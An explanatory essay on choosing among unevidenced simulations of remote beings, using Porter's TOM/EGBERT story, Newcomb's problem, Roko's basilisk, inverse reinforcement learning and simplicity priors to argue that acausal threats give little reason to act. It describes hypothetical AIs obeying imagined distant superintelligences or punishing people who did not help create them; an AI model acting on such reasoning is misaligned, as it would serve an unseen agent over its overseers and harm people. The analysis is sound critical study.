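# Choosing among the many possible simulations of another being when there is no evidence to decide which is correct

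## What is the problem, and how did it arise?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. In many of its problems, the outcome depends on a second agent that the chooser knows something about, through past dealings or at least a message. The selection problem arises when the other being is so remote, perhaps in another universe or the far future, that no evidence of it can ever reach the chooser. The chooser can still build a model of the being, which is any representation that could be used to predict its behaviour, from a rough sketch to a full copy. It can also run the model step by step, as a simulation, to see what the being would do. But it can build countless such models, the beings they represent want different things, and no observation favours any of them. The problem is to decide which of these models, if any, the chooser should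 act on.

This problem bears on an unusual kind of threat, one that the target learns of only by modelling the threatener and working out that the threatener would make it. Some people have found such threats frightening. Others think the selection problem makes them ineffective. So it matters whether anything besides evidence can pick out one model from the rest and, if nothing can, whether there is any point in making such threats or responding to them.

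### TOM and EGBERT

Mitchell Porter described the problem concisely in a 2024 discussion on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this debate began. Porter was answering a post which argued that, unless their designers took great care, AI systems would by default fall under the influence of distant superintelligences, minds far more capable than any human's. In Porter's story, people on Earth build an AI called TOM. Elsewhere in the multiverse, a superintelligence called EGBERT has, for unfathomable reasons, created a trillion simulations of TOM. EGBERT has no contact with Earth, and both the planet and its AI are only hypothetical to EGBERT. TOM somehow deduces, or comes to suspect, that EGBERT and the copies exist. Since the copies outnumber the original by a trillion to one, TOM concludes that it is almost certainly a copy and therefore at EGBERT's mercy. This belief leaves the TOM on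 Earth open to pressure from EGBERT, even though EGBERT cannot affect it directly.

Porter had three questions about this. What grounds does TOM have for believing that EGBERT exists? How could TOM find out what EGBERT wants? And why should TOM obey EGBERT when there might equally be an EGBERT-2, with a trillion simulated TOMs of its own and different wishes? As far as Porter knew, nobody had offered coherent answers in the fourteen years since ideas of this kind first became notorious.

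Porter could see only one basis for believing in EGBERT, a doctrine on which all possible worlds exist, such as modal realism or some kind of many-worlds theory. Anyone who accepts EGBERT on that basis must also accept EGBERT-2, EGBERT-3 and all the others, with their contradictory agendas. The number of copies does not help TOM choose among them, since EGBERT-2 has a trillion too. And it is not obvious that copies are in the majority across all worlds. Porter asked what fraction of possible worlds contain a being that blackmails TOMs, and whether such beings make enough copies to outweigh the TOMs that nobody is simulating.

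Another participant suggested that TOM could discover EGBERT's wishes by picking up on hints, as one does with a person who will not speak plainly, but added that one should not actually do this. Porter replied that the TOM on Earth cannot receive a hint from EGBERT, because the two are causally isolated. The simulated TOM is by hypothesis identical to the one on Earth, so it cannot be receiving hints either. A TOM that did receive a real hint would know at once that it was in a simulation, and would be in the ordinary situation of a captive dealing with a captor. It would no longer be uncertain about which TOM it was, and the whole scenario depends on that uncertainty.

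Porter conceded that if simulations of TOM really do outnumber the unsimulated TOM, it is rational for TOM to decide on that basis, and no special safeguard protects it from doing so. But Porter objected to inferring from that principle one particular EGBERT with one particular set of wishes.

### Newcomb's problem, where the predictor comes with the puzzle

One participant answered Porter by asking whether Porter would "one-box". The phrase comes from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe an agent facing a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast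 the choice and left. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the agent would take only that box.

An evidential decision theorist picks the act that would be the best news. If she takes one box, there is a 99 per cent chance that the million is there, for an expected $990,000. If she takes both, the chance is 1 per cent, for an expected $11,000, so she takes one box. A causal decision theorist considers only what the act would cause, and the million is already in the box or it is not. If *p* is the probability that it is, taking one box has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

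Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus, then sides with the causal theorists on every version that people could stage with present technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a partial compromise. A rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box, because the predictor responds to the disposition, even if taking one box is irrational when the moment comes. Having a good disposition can differ from performing a good act in a similar way when people make threats.

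Yudkowsky and Soares defend a further option, functional decision theory. Its adherents treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output of that function would have the best results. The predictor must have some representation of the agent, whether a mental picture, notes on paper or a computer simulation. If the representation is good, the two are like working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees one return 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure the other will return the same answer. An agent who reasons this way takes one box, because it does not imagine taking both while a competent predictor forecasts that it takes one.

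Two things can be correlated without this kind of dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the predictor with a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Abstaining from smoking would be evidence that a person lacks the lesion, but the lesion contains no model of the person's reasoning, so a follower of functional decision theory who enjoys smoking will smoke. Likewise, an agent's reasoning should not affect what a remote being does if that being has never modelled the agent.

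These theorists disagree, but none of them has to ask *which* predictor filled the boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy ends its description of the set-up, "The agent knows all these features of his decision problem." As Neal spells it out, the predictor is part of the physical world, examines each participant in a room before making its forecast, and fills the boxes by a rule the participants know. An outside observer could estimate its accuracy from how often it has been right, and that accuracy need not be near-perfect for the puzzle to arise. The participants believe all this on evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of being mistaken while they deliberate.

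The puzzle depends on the agent knowing which choice the predictor rewards. Suppose there are two predictors, each 99 per cent accurate. One rewards people it expects to take one box, and the other rewards people it expects to take both. The agent thinks each is equally likely to have prepared the boxes. The million is then 50 per cent likely to be there whatever the agent does, so the expected values are $500,000 for taking one box and $501,000 for taking both, and even an evidential decision theorist takes both. An accurate predictor has no influence over someone who cannot tell what it rewards. TOM knows less than this agent, because the candidates are not limited to two and there is no evidence that any of them exists.

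Porter drew a similar contrast, arguing that Newcomb's problem requires only the belief that the predictor can predict the player accurately. That belief can be reasonable, for instance if the player is a program and the predictor has a copy. The other participant in the discussion asked how such a program would know that it was not the copy. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the player's thoughts. On a functionalist view, which holds that a mind depends on how its states function and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious too, and nobody deliberating in front of the boxes could tell whether they were the player or the simulation. In that case causal decision theory also favours taking one box, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to put the money in.

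TOM's worry therefore does not depend on any unusual theory of choice. A TOM that reasoned in strictly causal terms would still have to care about EGBERT if it had good grounds for thinking it was one of EGBERT's copies, but it lacks those grounds.

### Acausal trade and acausal threats

Two agents' choices are acausally related when they are linked through each agent's reasoning about the other, with no signal or physical influence passing between them. The simplest case is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and know that they reason alike. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each twin receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Twins who follow causal decision theory both defect, because defecting earns each an extra $1,000 whatever the other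 does, and so each receives $1,000. Twins who follow functional decision theory reason that the same deliberation is happening in both rooms and will end the same way, so both cooperate and each receives $1,000,000.

Acausal trade extends the idea to agents who are not twins. Without communicating, each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same. For example, one agent's projects might need time, while its universe has plenty of space but little time. A second agent might have the opposite needs and surroundings. Neither can do much for its own projects, but both would gain if each used its surroundings for the other's. Unlike the twins, who knew how their partner reasoned, each of these agents must estimate how likely it is that a partner with suitable wants and habits of thought exists at all. The selection problem therefore arises in trade even when no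 one makes threats.

An acausal threat resembles an acausal trade but uses a penalty instead of a favour. *Is acausal extortion possible?*, a forum question by a newcomer to LessWrong, describes the threatener as applying "a negative incentive to influence the behavior of another agent". Both parties to a trade end up better off than if neither had ever thought of the other, so both have some reason to look for partners. The target of a threat, however, would have been better off if the threatener had never thought of it, so it has nothing to gain by looking for threateners.

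The best-known example dates from July 2010, when a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, might commit itself to punishing people who had known it could exist and had not helped to create it, because the expectation of punishment would have moved them to help. Roko relied on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory proposed by the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and meant the argument as a reason against building that kind of AI. Other users rejected it, mainly because such an AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by punishing anybody for the past. Yudkowsky deleted the post with an angry comment and banned the subject for about five years. He later called his outburst foolish and said it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right; he had feared that some repaired variant of the idea might harm readers.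 Outside sites took the ban as proof that the forum believed the argument, and "Roko's basilisk", named after the mythical creature that kills with a glance, became famous. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post from 2023, the moderators still heard about once a month from a new user who was anxious about the basilisk or something similar. These users would often be told why they need not worry, then come back with an edge case that the explanation had not covered. Answering edge cases one at a time cannot settle the matter, because there is no end to the beings that could possibly exist.

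### What the target would have to know

People who discuss Roko's argument often begin with a simpler case, in which Alice lives before Bob. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice has Bob's exact source code and is certain that he will exist one day, so she can read his threat in the code before he exists. If the code showed that Bob reasoned causally, she would know that he wouldn't waste resources on rewarding or punishing a past decision.

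Alice is so vulnerable because, in the story, she knows that the threatener will exist, what it demands, and whether it would follow through. In ordinary blackmail, a letter provides the first two and the blackmailer's circumstances are some evidence about the third, but TOM has no letter.

Modelling EGBERT does not show TOM that EGBERT exists, though it may seem to. TOM could write out EGBERT's complete program and be no closer to knowing whether anything runs it. The trillion-to-one odds don't help, because they apply only if EGBERT is real.

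The target must also know what the being demands. Someone who knew that a being would punish disobedience, but not what it wanted done, could not act on that knowledge. In Roko's scenario, the target can infer what the being wants from its supposed interest in coming into existence, but only after settling on that being. It is just as easy to describe a rival that objects to the same help. EGBERT's demands are even harder to infer, because it already exists in its own universe and does not depend on TOM for its existence.

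Follow-through means carrying out the threat after the target has complied or refused, when it can no longer affect that choice. This uses up resources, so the threatener would do best if the target believed in the punishment but it never took place. The target therefore needs to know that this being would really carry out the punishment, even though pretending to be willing would take fewer resources. The target also needs to know that the being predicts well enough to punish refusers and spare those who comply. Yudkowsky has said that nobody on Earth, including himself, knows enough to get into this position even by trying.

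These requirements multiply. Let *E* be the proposition that the being exists, *D* that it demands a certain act, and *F* that it would follow through against those who refuse and only against them. If the threatened harm is *L*, then the expected harm that the act averts is

*P*(*E*) × *P*(*D* given *E*) × *P*(*F* given *E* and *D*) × *L*.

That figure leaves out the downsides of the act itself and the possibility of a being that would punish it. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager raises the same possibility, since rival gods with opposite demands are as possible as the god the wager proposes. The formula does show why the objections to acausal threats are independent of one another. The selection problem affects the first two factors. Doubts about whether the threat would be carried out affect the third, and they would remain even if TOM knew exactly what EGBERT wanted.

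### The threatener's side

EGBERT is in no better position than TOM, because it has never observed Earth. To EGBERT, TOM is one of countless minds that might exist, and a threat is worth making only if it reaches a mind that exists and will give in. Unlike Newcomb's predictor, which can examine the participant in person, EGBERT would have to find TOM by reasoning alone or by simulating a large part of a universe from its beginning to see who appears in it.

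If EGBERT is missing *b* bits of the information that would single out TOM, 2^*b* equally likely candidates fit what it knows. If it divides its simulations evenly, each candidate gets 1/2^*b* of them. Forty bits is about as much information as five characters of plain text, far less than any realistic description of a mind contains. If EGBERT is missing forty bits, roughly 1.1 trillion candidates remain, and its trillion simulations come to slightly less than one per candidate.

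EGBERT could respond by simulating a coarser model. If what matters is the function an agent computes when it decides, as functional decision theorists hold, then one coarse model might represent a large class of minds that reason alike about threats. But a coarse model predicts each member of the class less well. It is also no longer an exact duplicate that TOM couldn't tell from itself, which TOM's fear of being a copy depended on.

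The two searches also depend on each other. EGBERT gains by threatening TOM only if TOM has picked EGBERT from all the beings it could model and has read EGBERT's wishes correctly. But TOM has a reason to pick EGBERT only if EGBERT has picked TOM from all the minds it could copy. A human blackmailer avoids this problem by sending a letter, which EGBERT cannot do.

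## Can simulating a being tell you anything about one you have never observed?

In a LessWrong discussion about whether minds in isolated universes could communicate by talking to simulations of each other, one participant argued that nobody can use simulations to find out which minds exist. Suppose someone remains unsure of a fact even after long reflection. She can simulate minds in worlds where it is true and minds in worlds where it is false. If she chooses which minds to simulate according to the probabilities she already holds, she gets the same probabilities back, and choosing in any other way will give her misleading results.

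### Three beings and one simulation

Suppose TOM is sure that exactly one of three beings, A, B and C, exists, which is far more than it could know. It has a complete program for each, and gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. TOM runs B's program to find out what B would want done with an empty plot of land, and learns that B would want it left bare.

By Bayes' theorem, this result should raise the probability of B only if the result was more likely given B's existence than given A's or C's. But B's program produces the same output whether or not anything in another universe is running it. If *q* is the probability that TOM gave this output beforehand, *q* is the same on all three hypotheses, and the new probability of B is

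0.3*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.3*q* + 0.2*q*) = 0.3.

The other two weights also stay the same. A message from outside could change all three. If B would send a certain message with probability 0.9, and A and C would each send it with probability 0.1, then receiving it would raise the probability of B to 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79.

TOM might instead choose at random which being to simulate. If it draws a thousand times using its own weights, it will simulate B about 300 times, which only reproduces the 0.3 it started with. If it gives each being an equal chance and treats the results as evidence of how likely each one is, it will conclude that C has a probability of one third. It would then pay up to 33 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if C exists, though the ticket is worth 20 cents by its original weights. A person with the same original weights who simulates only B because it is the most vivid,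 and then acts as if B were real, should expect to be wrong seven times in ten.

The second half of the argument is a little too strong. TOM could run C out of curiosity, remember that it gave C a probability of only 0.2, and not make a mistake. It would be mistaken only if it treated its choice of what to run as evidence about what exists.

Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about whether computer simulations are experiments. In *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, Beisbart and Norton (2012) distinguish two ways of learning about the world, discovery and inference. In discovery, a researcher interferes with a system and observes it, as Robert Millikan did when he suspended charged oil drops in an electric field to measure the charge of an electron. Inference requires no contact with the world, but it can only transform knowledge that somebody already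 has. They classify simulations as inference, including Monte Carlo simulations, which look more like experiments because they use random numbers.

One of their examples estimates π/4, which is about 0.7854, by averaging √(1 − *x*²) over random values of *x* between 0 and 1. One run gave 0.8163 with a hundred values and 0.7851 with ten thousand. The estimates converge on a value that the formula fixed from the start, so the random numbers add nothing to what the formula already determined. TOM's random draws converge on 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the same reason.

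Boge (2018) disagrees with this classification in *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, and regards simulations as surrogate experiments, which researchers knowingly perform on the wrong kind of system because it has "an exploitable connection to the system of interest". Weather forecasters have this connection because they start from measurements of the atmosphere and can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* counts the procedures that justify inferences about the system being modelled as part of simulation. TOM has no measurements of EGBERT to start from and no way to check the result, so Boge's account helps it no more than Beisbart and Norton's does.

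Porter, who also took part in the discussion of isolated universes, pointed out that someone who talks to a simulated being is interacting only with the simulation. Even a simulation that began as a perfect match might not stay one. The real being might hear street noise or be interrupted by a colleague, and the two would diverge unless the simulated being had the same experience.

### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

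The person who had started the discussion replied that people do learn things by thinking, without making any new observation. For example, someone who doesn't know the millionth digit of π can compute it without further evidence, because the definition of π already determines the digit.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties of reasoning about a world that contains the reasoner, defines logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. It contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game and can hold every possible game in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what any sequence of button presses would do in each of them, so his uncertainty is entirely empirical. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand, and her mind is too small to hold it. She could know the exact laws and starting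 conditions of her universe and still be unsure of most of what follows from them.

Ordinary probability theory describes reasoners like Alexei. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the example that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A reasoner whose probabilities respect logic must give this claim a probability of 0 or 1, even if nobody has computed the digit. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that can give such claims probabilities in between and improves them over time. If late digits of π are hard to predict, it learns to give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

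Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. In classical information theory, a deterministic process cannot meaningfully add information to its input. Yet AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became better than any human player. Its strategies followed from the rules, but no observer with realistic computing power could have seen them just by reading the rules.

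TOM can therefore learn what B would do by simulating B, but it can't learn this way whether B, rather than some other possible being, is the one that exists. Similarly, AlphaZero learned to play games whose rules its programmers had supplied, but playing chess could not have taught it whether people in a distant country play chess.

The two kinds of uncertainty combine when TOM asks what the real being wants. Suppose TOM already knows that A would want a garden on the plot and that C would not care. Before running B, it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B would want the plot bare. The probability that the real being wants the plot bare is then 0.3 (the chance that the real being is B) × 0.6, or 0.18. The run shows that B would want it bare, which raises the probability to 0.3. If the run had shown otherwise, the probability would have fallen to zero. However thoroughly TOM studies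 B, this figure cannot rise above 0.3. In terms of the earlier formula for averted harm, running a complete program can settle what a being would demand and whether it would follow through, but it does not change the probability that the being exists.

A simulation requires a program that is complete enough to run. Countless programs fit the description "a superintelligence that copies TOM", so TOM has to fill in every detail that the description leaves open, and different details may produce different demands. TOM is then mostly uncertain about which of many possible beings is real, rather than about what a single being wants.

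TOM would face the same limit if it proved things about B instead of running it, because the proofs would still only be about B's program. The LessWrong post *acausal normalcy* recommends using proofs instead of simulation because they take less computation and avoid the endless regress of two agents simulating each other.

Working out what a hypothesis implies can change its weight if it turns out to explain evidence already in hand. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from Newtonian predictions when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounted for the discrepancy. This strongly supported his theory, even though he had learned nothing new about Mercury. The case is a puzzle for Bayesians, because evidence that a scientist already has should not be able to confirm anything further. Kinney (2019) describes a solution that Daniel Garber proposed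 in 1983, in which the scientist updates on the newly discovered logical fact that the theory entails the evidence. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects solutions of this type and argues that standard Bayesian reasoning can handle the case.

Whichever of them is right, the support for relativity depended on an observation somebody had made. TOM could benefit in the same way only if A, B and C implied different things about what TOM has already seen. The existence of a being in a sealed-off universe implies nothing about events on Earth. If such a being runs exact copies of TOM, the copies have the same experiences as the original, so TOM's experiences cannot be evidence for one such being over another.

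### When behaviour does not reveal what a being wants

Even if TOM could watch the real EGBERT in every possible situation, it might not be able to tell what EGBERT wants. Economists and computer scientists both try to infer people's preferences from their choices, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used them to improve route quality in Google Maps by 16 to 24 per cent. Both fields usually assume that people act to maximise an expected reward. Even with that assumption, several reward functions can explain the same choices, and according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this ambiguity can persist with infinite data. Some of it is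 harmless because, for instance, doubling every reward doesn't change anyone's choices.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without assuming that the agent is rational. They represent the agent's behaviour as a policy *π*, which specifies what it does in every situation. A reward function *R* scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer who knows *π* perfectly looks for a planner and a reward function such that *p*(*R*) = *π*.

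The trouble is that any reward function can be made to fit any policy. One only has to choose a planner that produces *π* whatever reward function it receives. B's behaviour towards the empty plot, for example, has at least three explanations:

- B wants the plot bare and is good at getting what it wants.
- B wants a garden, but its planning is reversed, so that it always does what serves its goal worst.
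- B follows a fixed routine and wants nothing.

The reversed explanation works because two minus signs cancel. If the reversed planner −*p* does with any reward function what *p* would do with the negative of that function, then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = *π*. Observing B further cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because they all predict the same behavior in every situation.

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates a pair. Adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program, so a reasonable pair and its reversed counterpart are about equally simple. The fixed routine is also close to the simplest explanation, because it requires little more than the policy itself. A pair that matches human judgements about what someone wants probably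 needs a longer program, because it has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems greater for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results about the degenerate pairs for programming languages that can express these simple operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex.

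A critic on LessWrong disputed that conjecture, arguing that the reasonable pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour, since human behaviour is complex too. The critic also thought the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. One could "explain" the whole history of the universe by an empty beginning and a law that lists everything that happens afterwards, yet physicists still trust simplicity to help them find the real laws. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and would be finished once they could predict everything. Someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which part of the person's behaviour reflects preferences and which part reflects mistakes. The critic answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and need to separate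 laws from starting conditions to work that out.

The critic is right that Armstrong and Mindermann did not show that the reasonable pair is more complex than its rivals, but the problem of reversed goals does not depend on that claim. Even if the reversed pair is slightly longer, a different programming language could eliminate or reverse such a small difference. In *bias in rationality is much worse than noise*, Armstrong distinguishes this problem from more familiar radical scepticism, such as the worry that a demon is deceiving us. Those worries usually turn out not to matter in practice, whereas mistakes about preferences do, and simplicity does not correct them.

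The result is less troubling for the target of a threat than for someone who wants to help a being get what it values. TOM mainly needs to know what EGBERT would do if TOM complies or refuses. If EGBERT would punish refusal, it matters little to TOM whether EGBERT would do so from desire or from routine. TOM could predict EGBERT's response from its complete policy without knowing what EGBERT wants.

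But TOM does not have a complete policy, and people who reason about remote beings usually start instead from a supposed goal and deduce what the being would do to achieve it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem undermines this deduction too, because for any goal and any behaviour, some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. Even someone certain of a being's goal could not deduce a single action from it without knowing something about how the being plans. Roko's argument, for example, needed assumptions about both what the future AI would want and how it would reason.

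### What does count as evidence about a mind

People successfully infer one another's wishes every day, which a record of behaviour alone would not let them do. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people also rely on shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not learn these assumptions from observation. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that an observer who correctly models a person's irrationality can learn more about the person's goals than if the person were rational. Wrongly assuming rationality can leave the observer worse off than making no inference at all. Nobody has comparable knowledge of EGBERT's biases.

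A being's source code is excellent evidence of what it will do, if the code came from that being. A copy taken from a running machine is evidence because its contents depend on what is in the machine. A program that TOM invented would not be evidence about EGBERT, even if it matched EGBERT's code exactly, because TOM would have written the same program if EGBERT had never existed. Even genuine code may not make a being's goals obvious, since a programmer could label the same module "beliefs" or "preferences" without changing what the program does. Armstrong has suggested further assumptions that might help, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

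Shared origin is another source of evidence. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, considers how a person can infer from someone else's behaviour that it has the same mental cause as her own. A generalisation from one case is weak by itself, but it is stronger if the two people are related, because they may have inherited both the behaviour and its mental cause from a common ancestor. That explanation is simpler than one in which the same behaviour evolved twice from different causes. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma have even better evidence, since they know that they reason alike.

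The person who had asked about isolated universes also relied on shared origin. When Porter objected that the two creatures' surroundings would have to match, this person suggested that their universes might have split from a single universe. If the creatures knew this, their common past would give each of them real information about the other, and the simulations would only help them work out what that information implies. TOM and EGBERT have no common past that TOM knows of. Finding EGBERT easy to imagine as angry, calculating or patient doesn't help either, because people's ability to read minds evolved for dealing with other people and may produce a confident answer about a being to which it does not apply.

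Finally, it helps to know what process selected a mind. Someone who learns that a program has won a chess tournament can infer that it plays well without seeing its code or any of its games. Natural selection gives a similar reason to expect that a wild animal will avoid injury. Such inferences predict general tendencies better than exact goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann caution that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. TOM could suppose that evolution also operates in other universes and form some general expectations about the minds it produces there. Those expectations would apply equally to EGBERT and EGBERT-2, and they would not include what either wants from TOM.

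## Can prior probabilities make the choice when evidence cannot?

TOM began with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and running their programs did not change those probabilities. Nothing had justified them. They were TOM's prior, the set of probabilities an agent gives to hypotheses before it has evidence about them. If some priors are more reasonable than others, a reasonable one might favour EGBERT over EGBERT-2 without any observation. The axioms of probability cannot supply such a prior. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they let people calculate new probabilities from old ones but leave the initial ones almost entirely open.

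People who discuss acausal threats have tried several ways of assigning prior probabilities without evidence. Some give every possible being the same weight, while others favour beings that are simple to describe or that many people have heard of. Another approach is to ask what would have brought such a being into existence.

### Equal weights

If an agent knows no reason to favour any of several alternatives, it seems natural to give them all the same probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes named this rule the principle of indifference in 1921, though he criticized it. It works well for dice, where three of the six faces are even, so the chance of an even number is 3/6. But people know a great deal about dice, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that anyone applies the principle in complete ignorance outside artificial examples. TOM's ignorance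 of EGBERT is about as close to complete as possible.

But the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose TOM knows that a being wants something done with the empty plot, but not what. Either the being wants the plot left bare or it doesn't, so TOM gives "bare" a probability of 1/2. By the same reasoning, "a garden" gets 1/2 and so does "a house". The being can want only one of these, so the probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 3/2. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes, derives the same contradiction from an object that might be red, black, blue or some other colour.

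TOM cannot avoid this by using only the finest division, in which no possibility splits into smaller ones, because any demand can be divided further. Suppose TOM starts with three possible demands, a bare plot, a garden and a house, and gives each a probability of 1/3. If it then lists ten sorts of garden separately, it has twelve possibilities, and the probability of a garden rises to 10/12, although TOM has learned nothing about the being. Dividing the bare plot into sand, gravel and clay lowers it to 10/14.

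The same difficulty arises with quantities. Suppose a being wants a square pond with sides of up to two metres. If TOM spreads its probability evenly over the length of the side, there is a 1/2 chance that the side is under one metre. But the pond's area can be up to four square metres, and a side under one metre means an area under one square metre. If TOM spreads its probability evenly over the area instead, the chance that the side is under one metre is 1/4.

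The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about a straight line drawn at random across a circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint. The post concludes that "random" has no meaning until somebody specifies the selection process. The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to single out one answer by requiring it to respect the symmetries of the problem. Philosophers dispute whether this works for circles, and nobody has found comparable symmetries among the wishes of unknown beings.

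Equal weights are impossible if the list of possible beings is infinite. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so TOM can number the beings 1, 2, 3 and so on, but it will never reach a last one. Their probabilities must add up to 1. If each being has a probability of one in a million, the first two million already add up to 2. Any other positive probability also gives a total above 1 once enough beings are counted. If each has a probability of zero, the total is zero.

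The last step relies on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an endless series of mutually exclusive possibilities is the sum of their probabilities. The axiom is controversial. Andrey Kolmogorov, who set out the standard axioms in 1933, called his restriction to cases that satisfy it arbitrary. Without it, TOM could give each being a probability of zero and the whole list a probability of 1. It might then measure a demand's share by how often the demand appears along the list. If beings that want the plot bare alternate with beings that want a garden, half of them want it bare. But TOM could also list two of the first kind for every one of the second, and then two thirds want it bare. Every being still appears exactly once, because neither kind ever runs out.

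If TOM keeps the axiom, its prior must favour some beings over others, but it has no guidance about which ones.

### The argument from 10^100 hypotheses

In a LessWrong discussion of acausal extortion, one participant argued that there are so many possible beings that each is negligible. An agent willing to trade with unseen beings has to consider every one it can conceive of, because it has no information about which of them might be interested in a mind like its own. The participant took 10^100 as a modest number of hypotheses on each side and thought 10^(10^20) more realistic.

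With the modest number, suppose that exactly one of the beings exists and picks its target at random. The chance that it has picked a particular target and is the being that target has in mind is 10^−100 × 10^−100, or 10^−200. The participant concluded that the expected gain would not justify using even an attojoule (10^−18 joules) of energy to think about the subject.

The person who had started the discussion correctly objected that this treats all possible trades as equally likely, which is too simple. The figure of 10^100 is a count of hypotheses, and turning it into a probability requires the principle of indifference. A prior that gave one being a probability of 1/1000 would satisfy the axioms of probability just as well, however many alternatives there were.

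Even if the weights are equal, the argument has another weakness, because TOM needs to know only what the being wants done, not which being it is. If a fifth of the 10^100 beings wanted the plot bare, that demand would have a probability of 0.2, even though each being's probability was tiny. The length of the list therefore does not make the demands negligible, and TOM would have to compare each one with its rivals. The other factor of 10^−100, the chance that the being has picked out TOM, is harder to dismiss. The objector suggested that one model might cover most people who think about the subject, which would raise that chance but make the model coarser.

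A commenter on *who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong post that defends the idea of such trades, gave a different version of the argument. In the post, a student of history finds evidence that an old civilisation would reward anyone who left an apple in a particular place, and concludes that its descendants might still do so. The commenter replied that someone in a truly acausal trade has no such evidence. Civilisations that care about apples in that place might make up 10^−100 or less of the possible ones, and half of those might want the place kept free of apples.

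The estimate of one half matters more here than the estimate of 10^−100, because it is the reason for thinking that leaving an apple does no good on balance. It is also a guess that opposite wishes are equally common, which a prior based on simplicity offers some way to check.

### Simplicity

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the common preference for simple theories into a prior. It gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the hypothesis in a fixed computer language. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a being that takes 300 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 310.

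The weight the formula gives a program can be interpreted as the chance that coin flips, fed to a computer as bits, would spell out that program. For a 300-bit program, that chance is 2^−300. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1, even though there are infinitely many programs. This prior can therefore cover an infinite list, which equal weights could not.

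It also limits how far the weights of opposite goals can differ. Let *R* be a reward function, and let −*R* be the same function with every score reversed. Anyone who has a program for *R* can turn it into a program for −*R* by adding an instruction to change the sign. If that instruction takes *c* bits, then *K*(−*R*) is at most *K*(*R*) + *c*. Changing the sign again restores *R*, so *K*(*R*) is also at most *K*(−*R*) + *c*. The two lengths therefore differ by at most *c*, and

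2^−*c* ≤ (weight of −*R*) / (weight of *R*) ≤ 2^*c*.

If the instruction takes ten bits, neither goal can have more than 1,024 times the weight of the other.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove a bound of this kind for a goal and a planner that are both reversed. The same reasoning applies when only the goal is reversed, so that the being competently pursues the opposite. It also applies to demands, since a program that objects to a planted plot needs only a short addition to object to a bare one instead.

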